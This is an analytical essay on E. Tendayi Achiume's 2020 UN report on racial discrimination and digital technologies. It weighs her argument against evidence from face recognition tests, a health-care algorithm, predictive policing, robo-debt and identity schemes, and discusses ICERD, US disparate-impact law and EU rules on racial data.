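# E. Tendayi Achiume's 2020 UN report on racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies

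## The report and its structural argument

*Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (A/HRC/44/57, 18 June 2020) is a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council by E. Tendayi Achiume, a Zambian-born law professor who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on racism. She argues that digital systems, especially those that use large data sets and artificial intelligence to make predictions about people, reproduce racial inequality and often deepen it. She also argues that engineers cannot solve this alone, and that human rights law already obliges states to prevent the harm and repair it.

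The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, appoints independent experts called Special Rapporteurs, each to study one subject or one country. They can visit countries that invite them, write to governments about alleged abuses and report in public, but they cannot order anyone to do anything. The post is unpaid, and Achiume was not on the UN's staff, as UN News noted in *Independent rights expert says emerging technologies entrenching racism, discrimination* when she presented her findings in July 2020. She held the mandate from 2017 to 2022 while teaching at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

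Earlier human rights work on technology had mostly dealt with privacy, free expression and online hate. Achiume wrote her report partly out of "deep frustration" at how often race was missing from UN debates on the subject, according to *Technology & Human Rights* (2020), an account from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University.

Achiume drew on expert meetings in Geneva and at UCLA, research by university centres at Harvard and New York University, interviews with researchers, and replies to a public call for submissions. One of the UCLA hosts was the Promise Institute for Human Rights, where she was faculty director. The other, the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, announced in *New Report Published on Human Rights, Race, and Tech* that the discussions there would inform her report, and thanked the Knight Foundation for funding the work. Achiume built her argument from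 other people's findings and ran no experiments of her own. Some of her cases come from submissions by campaigning organisations, so the strength of each claim depends on the source in its footnote. The treaties she cites bind the states that joined them, but her report is not binding and her reading of those treaties is advice.

### Three forms of discrimination

The report is about what Achiume calls emerging digital technologies, which are networked and predictive systems, many of them using big data and AI. It puts some emphasis on algorithms that make decisions or help officials make them. Achiume distinguishes three ways such systems can discriminate.

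Achiume describes direct discrimination as having an explicit motive of intolerance or prejudice. Indirect discrimination occurs when a system leaves people worse off along lines of race, ethnicity or national origin, even if nobody intended it. This usually happens through a proxy, a measure that stands in for another. Several US states, for example, use software to estimate the risk a defendant poses, and Achiume lists postal codes among the factors such tools often weigh. In a segregated city, a postal code correlates closely with race, so the software can rate Black defendants as riskier even without data on race. This is why she rejects "colour-blind" policy, which leaves race out of the analysis and treats everyone the same.

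The third form, the racially discriminatory structure, arises when direct and indirect discrimination together undermine a group's rights in many areas of life at once. Her starkest example is China's treatment of the Uighurs, which combines cameras, face recognition, phone scans and compulsory DNA collection with police stops and detention.

The first two forms can be hard to tell apart. Achiume introduces proxies as a source of indirect discrimination, but a later summary from her institute, the Promise Institute for Human Rights' *Racial Discrimination and Emerging Digital Technologies* (2022), describes job-matching systems whose filters stand in for race as having directly discriminatory effects. Which form applies depends largely on why someone chose the filter, and outsiders can rarely see that.

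### How the argument runs

Paragraphs 7 to 23 present the report's causal argument, which rests on the claim that no technology is neutral. Achiume argues that the people who influence how a system works and what it is for build their own values and interests into it, and that the inequalities of the surrounding society also shape it. She cites the political theorist Langdon Winner in support. Her example is a test in which many face recognition algorithms misidentified Black and East Asian faces far more often than white ones.

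On a modest reading, the claim is close to a truism, because somebody decides what a system is for and what counts as success, and those decisions favour some outcomes over others. No experiment could refute that. A bolder reading is that the identity of the makers predicts which way a system will lean, and researchers can now test this on language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that when popular models described prominent political figures in the six official UN languages, the moral judgements in their answers differed with the region a model came from. But in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two standard surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every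 model, including the Chinese ones, answered more like the Americans. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model to play a Chinese person, changed this only slightly. Both results are strong evidence against neutrality, but the second suggests that the makers' own outlook is not the whole cause. The text from which the models learn is another obvious possible cause.

The next step in the argument concerns data, and it is the best supported. A machine-learning system finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, so it can pick up a prejudice that no programmer wrote down. Achiume distinguishes data that leave out or under-represent groups from "dirty" data, which people have distorted through bias or deliberate manipulation. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), one of her main sources, gives examples. A well-known collection of more than 15,000 face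 images contained only 7% Black faces, because its compilers took the pictures from the news media of the early 2000s. Amazon built an experimental tool that learned from the company's past hiring how to rank job applicants, and it began to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers changed the tool to treat such terms neutrally but could not be sure that this had removed the bias, and the company dropped the project.

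*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), published six months after the report, adds experimental support. The researchers had about 400 machine-learning engineers write algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from details on a job application. They randomly gave some engineers data with realistic gaps in whom it covered, and others data without those gaps. When they checked the predictions against the true test scores of 20,000 people, they found that biased predictions came mostly from biased data.

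Still, a developer has to decide what to do with the data, and Achiume adds that different ways of reaching the same goal distribute benefits and harms differently. For instance, a health-care algorithm that predicts patients' future costs will pick out different people from one that predicts their need. She cites Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* for cases in which officials automated decisions to make them fairer but ended up punishing the poor. Achiume reasons that such systems disproportionately harm racial minorities, who are more often poor.

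To show who makes these choices, Achiume cites figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. According to its *Digital Economy Report 2019*, seven "super platforms" (Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba) accounted for two thirds of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms. Achiume adds that Google handled 90% of internet searches and Facebook held two thirds of the social media market. She concludes that Silicon Valley's values shape the way many technologies work in places very far from it.

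The concentration was real, at least in 2019, but the companies are less concentrated in Silicon Valley than Achiume suggests. Tencent and Alibaba are Chinese, and Microsoft and Amazon are based in the Seattle area. UNCTAD itself warns that the digital economy does not follow the traditional North-South divide, because one developed country, the United States, and one developing country, China, lead it. Together they accounted for 90% of the 70 platforms' value. Achiume reports that figure a few paragraphs later without revising her point about Silicon Valley. Market value is also only a rough guide to whose values end up in a product.

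Achiume next considers who works at these firms. West and colleagues found that Black people made up 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% at both Facebook and Microsoft, while women were 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. They describe a "feedback loop" between discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory tools. Achiume writes, a little more cautiously, that technology from fields that exclude minorities is "likely to reproduce these inequalities". The workforce figures establish the exclusion but not that it causes biased products. For that causal claim, West and colleagues offer mainly examples of both problems in the same companies.

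Cowgill and colleagues tested something close to this claim and found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They did find that engineers from the same demographic group, men in particular, tended to make the same errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. The experiment is a limited test of the argument about race, because only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, and the researchers' check using otherwise identical applicants varied only gender. A deeper limit, as *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) points out, is that the engineers received a finished problem and had little part in framing it. Achiume is most concerned about the highest levels of decision-making, where people decide what to build and for whom. On the evidence so far, hiring a more diverse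 group of programmers for the same assignments is unlikely to reduce bias much unless the firm also combines their work. Whether greater diversity among senior decision-makers would do more is untested.

Some wealthy people fund racist platforms on purpose, but Achiume thinks the ordinary search for profit is the more powerful force, and it needs no racist intent. In an economy already unequal by race, she writes, maximising profit will "typically" be compatible with that inequality and will in many cases reinforce it. West and colleagues describe a study of Facebook that shows how this could happen. Advertisers set the same target audience for every job advert, but the company's delivery system showed lumber jobs disproportionately to white men and taxi-driving jobs to Black users. The advertisers neither intended this nor knew of it. Such cases support the claim that profitable products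 can discriminate, but Achiume offers no count to support "typically". Firms can also lose customers by selling them products that work badly for them, so the search for profit may sometimes discourage discrimination. When she presented the report, she went further, telling the Council, as UN News reported, that companies such as Facebook "actively profit from misinformation, discrimination and intolerance".

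The last part of Achiume's argument concerns who benefits from digital technologies. She cites figures from a 2018 UN report that 22% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 80% in Europe. Within the United States, a 2019 Pew Research Center survey found that 82% of white adults owned a desktop or laptop computer, compared with 58% of Black and 57% of Hispanic adults. In some remote Aboriginal communities in Australia, only 6% of residents had a computer in 2011. These gaps are large and well documented, but the one between continents reflects national wealth and infrastructure as well as any racial hierarchy, and none of them shows that a particular system discriminates. They matter to her argument because, in her account, the groups with the least access are often the most exposed to surveillance and other abuse. She therefore warns against expanding access in ways that increase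 this exposure.

### Why better modelling is not a cure

Achiume concludes in paragraphs 13 and 14 that the problem is mainly political, social and economic, and that inequality and discrimination "will not be 'cured' by more perfect modelling of equality and non-discrimination". She considers approaches that leave the problem to computer scientists, and ask them for unbiased data and algorithms, to be among the biggest obstacles. She thinks even specialists in algorithmic fairness pay too little attention to injustice in the wider society. She wants people who understand the politics and economics of racism to be involved at every stage, and the affected communities to have decision-making roles.

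Near the start of the argument, Achiume writes that AI systems, because they classify, are "at their core" what West and colleagues called "systems of discrimination". This sentence doesn't help the argument, because it blurs two meanings of "discriminate". The word can mean simply to tell things apart, which every classifier does by definition, or to treat people worse because of their group, which has to be investigated for each classifier. West and colleagues wrote that AI looks this way "from a high-level view" and immediately added that discrimination "is not evenly distributed", so a reader can at least see the meaning shift. Without those words, sorting sounds wrong in itself, even though a spam filter also sorts. Nothing later in the argument depends on this sentence, and the case for the conclusion rests on the empirical steps.

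Those steps do support the claim, as long as the claim is that engineering is not enough. If part of the harm comes from who owns a system, where the authorities use it and what they use it for, then a flawless model does not reduce that part and may even add to it. For example, a camera network that recognised Uighur faces without error would make police surveillance of Uighurs more effective and therefore more harmful to them.

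Achiume still sees a role for technical work. She says in the same paragraph that there is a "great need" for scrutiny of engineering quality, and that the problem is "not solely" a technological one. West and colleagues are harsher, calling the attempt to fix individual biases by adjusting a system "an exercise in futility". But Cowgill and colleagues found that better data did reduce bias. About a third of that gain came from the engineers working harder and responding more to incentives. Engineers who understood written advice on correcting for gaps in the data also produced less biased algorithms, but most did not follow it. So a technical remedy existed, but whether engineers applied it properly depended on training and management.

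Paragraphs 7 to 23 do not establish how much of the harm engineering could remove. Achiume objects to treating discrimination as "purely or largely" a technological problem, but how much of the problem is technological probably differs from one system to the next. Engineering fixes are also hard to separate from structural ones in practice. For example, making a health-care algorithm predict need instead of cost is a change to the software, but someone with authority over the budget has to want it.

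## Statistical studies and case reports behind the findings

Achiume supports her argument with two large statistical studies from late 2019 and a longer series of cases from policing, welfare and identity systems. Both studies are solid, though she takes one from a magazine and misstates the main result of the other. Nearly all the cases involve real harm, but in several there is little evidence that the harm fell along racial lines.

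### Face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government files of mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Only the mugshot files recorded race. For the other files, the researchers used country of birth instead, and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration so that birthplace could reasonably stand in for race.

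Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has set, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Grother and colleagues found large differences between groups mainly in false positive rates, which often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application photographs, which were of good quality, these rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3, and in the mugshots they were lowest for Black people.

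Achiume quotes *Scientific American*, which wrote that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to "inaccurately identify" a Black or East Asian face than a white one. This wording combines false negatives and false positives, which harm different people. A false negative at a border gate usually means a traveller has to try again, while a false positive in a police search can lead officers to an innocent person. The ratio also doesn't show how large the risk is. If a system wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million for one group and one in ten thousand for another, someone unlocking a phone would hardly notice either error rate. But a police force that compared a face with a million others from the same group would expect about one false match in the first case and a hundred in the second.

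The magazine correctly wrote "many" algorithms rather than "all", because there were important exceptions. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white ones, which suggests that the training data matter. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that false positives in searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots were higher for African American women, though not with every algorithm, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Grother and colleagues could detect no gap in false positives for a few search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. This is a difficulty for Achiume's warning against leaving the problem to engineers, because some engineers had apparently solved this part of it, although the police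 would not necessarily buy their product.

The researchers did not investigate causes, measure skin tone or use video from surveillance cameras. They also did not study the people who act on the results. In many investigations the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever the suspect is, so the outcome depends on how well an officer judges the list.

The gaps remain. NIST still publishes a comparison of each algorithm's best and worst results by age, sex and region of birth, last updated in March 2025. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positive gaps occur even with excellent photographs, and that too few training images of a group can cause them. In Britain, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary reported in November 2026 on police searches of stored images. It found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities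 as suspects, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that required further enquiries.

*AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), from CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, reports a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women. The figure matches tests that Britain's National Physical Laboratory ran on the algorithm used to search the Police National Database. At one setting, the laboratory found a rate of 0.04% for white people. British police were therefore using an algorithm with a very large racial gap years after NIST had tested some algorithms with no detectable gap, though the two laboratories used different images. The government has since promised an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial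 recognition technology*, 2026).

### The health-care algorithm

The second study concerns software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the software's inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

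Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the next year's medical costs, as it was built to do, about equally well for both groups. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so scores based on cost understated Black patients' relative need for care. The researchers say the likely reasons for the cost gap are unequal access to care, and distrust and bias in dealings with doctors.

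To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Achiume explains the mechanism correctly in paragraph 30 but misstates this result. She writes that the algorithm "failed to identify less than half the number of black patients" with complicated needs "as white patients". Read literally, this means the algorithm overlooked fewer Black patients than white ones, which is the reverse of her point. She probably meant it picked out fewer than half as many Black patients as a fair selection would have.

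The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used the patients' actual health, which no forecaster knows in advance. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The 26.7% figure is a better guide than the 46.5% figure to what a working replacement could achieve.

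The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together they changed what the algorithm predicted from cost alone to an index that combined cost and health, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, reports that with only 1,024 patient records, a diagnostic tool could identify the least biased outcome to predict.

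This result complicates Achiume's claim that better modelling will not cure discrimination. She is right if better modelling means predicting the same thing more accurately, because the cost forecast was already accurate and still biased. But choosing what to predict is also part of modelling, and here a different choice removed most of the measured bias. The revised score would send more sick Black patients to the programme, but it would not close the gap in spending or remove the reasons they had received less care. Doctors who reviewed the old algorithm's suggestions did not make up for its bias either. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had followed the score alone.

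### Predictive policing

Achiume discusses two different kinds of system under one heading in paragraphs 35 to 37. The Gangs Violence Matrix was a database of people whom London's Metropolitan Police suspected of gang links, ranked by the risk of violence. PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department used, forecast where crimes would occur and did not name suspects.

She reports that 78% of the people on the Matrix were Black, while 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence were Black, according to the police's own figures. The percentages measure different things, since someone can belong to a gang without committing such violence, and the second also depends on whom the police identify. But the gap is too wide for definitions alone to explain. Officers had discretion over whom to add, and reportedly relied on assumptions about race, age and class. The police also shared names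 with job centres, housing associations and schools, a practice that is well documented. Some of the men listed estimated that officers had stopped and searched them hundreds of times.

In 2018, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found serious breaches of the law. In November 2022, the Metropolitan Police settled a case brought by the campaign group Liberty, accepting that the way it ran the Matrix was unlawful and agreeing to remove more than 1,000 people. The force stopped using the database in February 2024 and replaced it with another tool for assessing the risk of violence.

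Achiume's discussion of PredPol relies on a submission from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group. She objects that police data are both "the product and the cause" of heavier surveillance in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. An invented example shows how such a feedback loop works. Two areas each have 100 offences a week, and police record 20 of them in the area they patrol and 10 in the other. The first area starts with 60 recorded offences and the second with 40, and police patrol whichever has more. After ten weeks the totals are 260 and 140, although offending is equal. The first area's share of recorded offences has risen from 60% to 65%, and it would eventually level off at two thirds. Police would have patrolled the same area if the totals had started at 51 and 49.

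The loop works only if patrols affect what the police record. If victims reported the offences themselves, and the police recorded 15 a week in each area wherever they patrolled, the totals after ten weeks would be 210 and 190, and the original gap would be shrinking as a share of the total.

This difference explains much of the disagreement among researchers. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, describe a simulation by the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who fed drug arrests from Oakland, California, into the kind of forecasting algorithm that PredPol used. It estimates the rate of crime in each small square of a city, n, at time t:

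λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum covers past recorded events, each at time tᵢ. Each event raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ, and this effect fades at a rate set by ω. The formula treats a burglary reported by a householder the same as a drug arrest made because an officer was there. When arrests are the input, each arrest raises the forecast and attracts more police. Lum and Isaac thus showed that biased records can create the loop, but not that any police force had produced it.

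Brantingham and colleagues used a field experiment in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received daily maps with twenty boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a police analyst drew it on the others, without officers knowing which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, most of which come from the public. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, but recorded crime there rose by a similar or greater proportion, and total arrests across each division stayed level or fell slightly.

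The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It cannot show that either kind of map was fair, because it included no days without maps and, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, the arrests may have been biased. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, which are a large part of what Achiume means by surveillance. Because the two kinds of map alternated in the same neighbourhoods, any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both.

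The number of arrests can also change while their ethnic mix stays the same. Inside the boxes, the researchers' tables show 82 arrests of Black people on the analysts' days and 182 on the algorithm's, after an adjustment for unequal numbers of days in one division. Across all three divisions, arrests of Black people fell slightly. The algorithm seems to have concentrated arrests in particular places more than it increased the total. Some counts are tiny, with only two Black people arrested in the analysts' boxes in one division. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, warn that trials in such small areas can lack the statistical power to detect real effects, even in a large city with a lot of property crime.

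Brantingham and Mohler also had a conflict of interest because they helped to found PredPol. R Street, a US think tank, notes in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* that several of the researchers who wrote the original 2015 study of the Los Angeles trial had a financial stake in the company. R Street also reports that a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

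The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the financial strain of the pandemic. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, took over part of its business.

### Surveillance, welfare and identity systems

Achiume's remaining cases illustrate what she calls racially discriminatory structures. The evidence of racial targeting is clearest for China. In 2018, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination raised the mass detention of Uighurs and the collection of their biometric data. In 2019, *The New York Times* reported that Chinese face recognition systems picked out Uighurs by their appearance and logged their movements. If a system is designed to find one ethnic group, a statistical comparison isn't needed to show a disparity.

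The technology's contribution to the detentions is harder to establish. Achiume writes that the technology "made possible" the wider system of discrimination, but a government can detain people without face recognition. Human Rights Watch provided some evidence of a connection in 2019, when it reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the Uighurs' home region, and found that it flagged people for officers to investigate. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uighurs and other Muslims there might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the findings, and that October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 not to debate them.

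Australia's robo-debt scheme did serious harm, but Achiume misdescribes the technology. She writes that it used machine learning to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. According to the Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023, the system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. This crude averaging involved no machine learning, so better training data would not have helped. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the average would be $1,000 for every fortnight, and the system would treat this person as having hidden earnings while on benefits.

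Achiume cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of the debt letters were false positives, when the system was sending about 20,000 a week. The legal fault affected more debts than these, since any debt based only on averaged income was unlawful. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government stopped relying on averaging in late 2019, and a class action settlement in 2021 brought the total of refunds, cancelled debts and compensation to about A$1.8 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

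The racial part of the case is mostly inference. Achiume reasons that Indigenous Australians were harmed most because they receive benefits at higher rates than white Australians and face more barriers to challenging a debt. The point about barriers is plausible, but higher benefit rates do not show that Indigenous people received more than their share of false debts. Averaging produced false debts for people whose earnings rose and fell during the year, and someone with no earnings would not have triggered one. Answering the question would require a count of false debts by ethnicity, and she cites none.

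India's Aadhaar and Kenya's Huduma Namba collect fingerprints and other biometric data and link them to access to public services. Achiume reports that some minorities in both countries could not get services or faced long vetting, and that disabled people struggled when they could not give a fingerprint or an iris scan. For India, she neither names the ethnic groups nor gives a rate of exclusion, so her evidence shows that there was a barrier but not how much more it affected some groups than others. India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare in 2018 but restricted its use by private companies. Aadhaar now covers more than a billion people, and in January 2025 the government widened the purposes for which private bodies may apply to use it.

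The inference is stronger for Kenya. For decades, officials had subjected Nubians, Somalis and some other minorities to extra vetting before issuing identity cards. Once every essential service required an identity number, people left without documents by that vetting stood to lose access to all of them. The new scheme would therefore have made the effects of existing discrimination worse. In October 2021 Kenya's High Court ruled the rollout of Huduma Namba cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to data protection. In 2023 a new government replaced the scheme with another digital identity, Maisha Namba, and in February 2025 President William Ruto announced an end to the extra vetting.

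## The legal argument and the recommendations

In paragraphs 44 to 68, Achiume turns from the harm digital systems do to what states must do about it. She writes that human rights law will "by no means be a panacea", but that it can help people identify discrimination and hold someone accountable for it. Her main source is the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (ICERD), a 1965 treaty that more than 180 states have joined. It gives her a firm basis for treating unintended discrimination as unlawful, but she gives much less guidance on how large a disparity must be to break the law.

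### What the treaty requires

Article 1(1) of ICERD covers any distinction or preference, and any exclusion or restriction, that is based on a person's race, colour, descent, or ethnic or national origin. It counts as racial discrimination if it has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. Achiume relies on the words "or effect". If a harmful effect is enough, nobody has to prove that a programmer or an official meant to discriminate.

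The other articles set out states' duties. Under article 2, public authorities must not discriminate, and states must review their policies and change or repeal laws that create or perpetuate discrimination. They must also take special measures to protect particular groups when circumstances warrant. Article 5 applies the principle of equality to civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights, and article 6 requires effective remedies. Article 7 requires states to combat prejudice through education, culture and information. Achiume concludes from these articles that states must detect and combat discriminatory design and use of technology. Article 7 adds least to the argument, because it is about people's prejudice, and a system can discriminate even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

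She adds that the ban on racial discrimination is a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by agreement. Lawyers widely accept this for deliberate discrimination, but she does not show that it extends to unintended effects.

The International Court of Justice has since accepted part of Achiume's reading, in a narrower form. In Ukraine v. Russia (January 2024), the court held that a measure that looks neutral can breach ICERD if convincing evidence shows that it harms an ethnic group disproportionately. But there is no breach if something unrelated to race or ethnicity explains the effect, and a "collateral or secondary" effect is not enough on its own.

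### A hiring algorithm that never sees race

Suppose a company uses software to decide which applicants to interview for warehouse jobs. The developer trained it on the records of past employees to predict who would stay for at least a year. The software uses each applicant's postcode and work history but not their race. It picks 300 of the 1,000 applicants from the ethnic majority and 30 of the 200 from a minority, so the interview rates are 30% and 15%.

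The company has drawn a distinction between applicants, and article 5 covers the right to work. The company had no discriminatory purpose, so the case depends on the effect, which is that minority applicants are half as likely to get an interview. On Achiume's reading, the company cannot defend itself just by showing that the software had no data on race.

She does not say what would count as a good defence. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that under a different treaty, the European Court of Human Rights treats a policy with a disproportionate effect as lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Suppose the company removes the postcode and retrains the software. The new version predicts almost as accurately who will stay, and it picks 50 of the 200 minority applicants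 instead of 30. The original version would then be hard to justify, because a nearly equivalent one did less harm. If the gap came from requiring a forklift licence that the job really needed, the company would have a much better defence.

Achiume sets no threshold for an unlawful disparity either. Zuiderveen Borgesius finds the same weakness in European law, where the outcome depends on all the circumstances of a case. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a group's selection rate suggests a problem if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example, the ratio is 50% for the original software and 83% for the revised version. A fixed figure makes the law more predictable, but it is crude because chance alone can push the ratio below four fifths when few people apply. A report addressed to every country can reasonably leave the figure open, but a government following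 Achiume's advice would still have to choose a standard.

Rejected applicants would struggle to get this far. Each sees only their own rejection, not the interview rates, and the company may not know the rates either if it keeps no record of ethnicity. Achiume acknowledges that contracts and intellectual property law shield many systems from scrutiny, and that sometimes even the programmers cannot explain how a system works. She does not propose shifting the burden of proof to the company. EU race equality law has done that since 2000, but only once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, and the applicants lack those facts.

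The AI Act of 2024, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026, offers another route. When their work requires it, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises the market. An equality body could therefore see documents that an applicant could not.

### The American retreat from the effects test

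American lawyers call indirect discrimination "disparate impact". The Supreme Court first recognised it in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Another firm, Potomac Law Group, explains in *Disparate Impact Under Fire* that employers have a defence if business necessity justifies a policy that has a disparate impact.

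The federal government has since turned against this approach. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that seeks to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs all agencies to give such enforcement low priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). It also directs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids racial discrimination by organisations receiving federal money. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the civil rights coalition Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, adds that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift existing injunctions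 based on disparate impact.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) point out in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* that the Justice Department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims under Title VI. A police force with federal funding therefore no longer risks such an investigation merely because its software affects one racial group much more than another. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025).

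The White House objects that disparate-impact liability leads to policies that rebalance outcomes along racial lines. An employer who fears a lawsuit could be tempted to hire by quota, but the business-necessity defence reduces that pressure. The warehouse company could also narrow its gap by dropping the postcode, without favouring anyone because of race.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so a rejected job applicant can still sue an employer under the 1991 law, and many states have similar laws of their own. Victims lose more under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce its disparate-impact rules, which left them dependent on federal agencies to act. They cannot rely on ICERD in American courts instead, because the United States declared when it joined the treaty in 1994 that its provisions could not be enforced there without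 further legislation. The United States still has an international obligation to address discriminatory effects, but its federal agencies are withdrawing one of the main ways of doing so.

### The dispute over racial data

Achiume's call to reject "colour-blind" regulation is easy to defend in the warehouse example, because leaving race out of the company's records would only hide the gap. In paragraph 49 she therefore urges states to collect and publish statistics broken down by race or ethnicity. She says people should identify their own group, and states should protect their privacy, be open about how they use the data and let the groups concerned take part. The data should also show how race combines with gender, disability and other characteristics. Her example of good practice is Britain's Race Disparity Audit, in which the government published figures on how people of different ethnicities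 fared in public services.

Some EU countries forbid such statistics, and Achiume writes that this prevents them from meeting their obligations. In France, the best-known case, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not classify people by ethnic origin or race, although researchers may use objective facts such as the country where someone's parents were born. Such limits reflect a fear that a state could use racial records to persecute people, and Achiume's account of China's treatment of the Uighurs shows that the fear is reasonable. The safeguards she lists would help, but a later government could abandon them and keep the data.

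Her claim also goes a little too far. Without any national statistics, an investigator can send an employer pairs of applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity. That method works well for direct discrimination but less well for the warehouse software, which ignores names and so would treat both applications alike. Finding that gap requires knowing or estimating the ethnicity of real applicants, so Achiume's case for better data is strong on indirect discrimination.

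EU law has moved some way towards her position. Data protection law forbids organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Article 4a, which the July 2026 amendments added to the AI Act, provides one for finding and correcting bias. An earlier version covered only developers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include hiring software. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI. They may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must not share the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had urged in January 2026 that the exception remain strictly limited.

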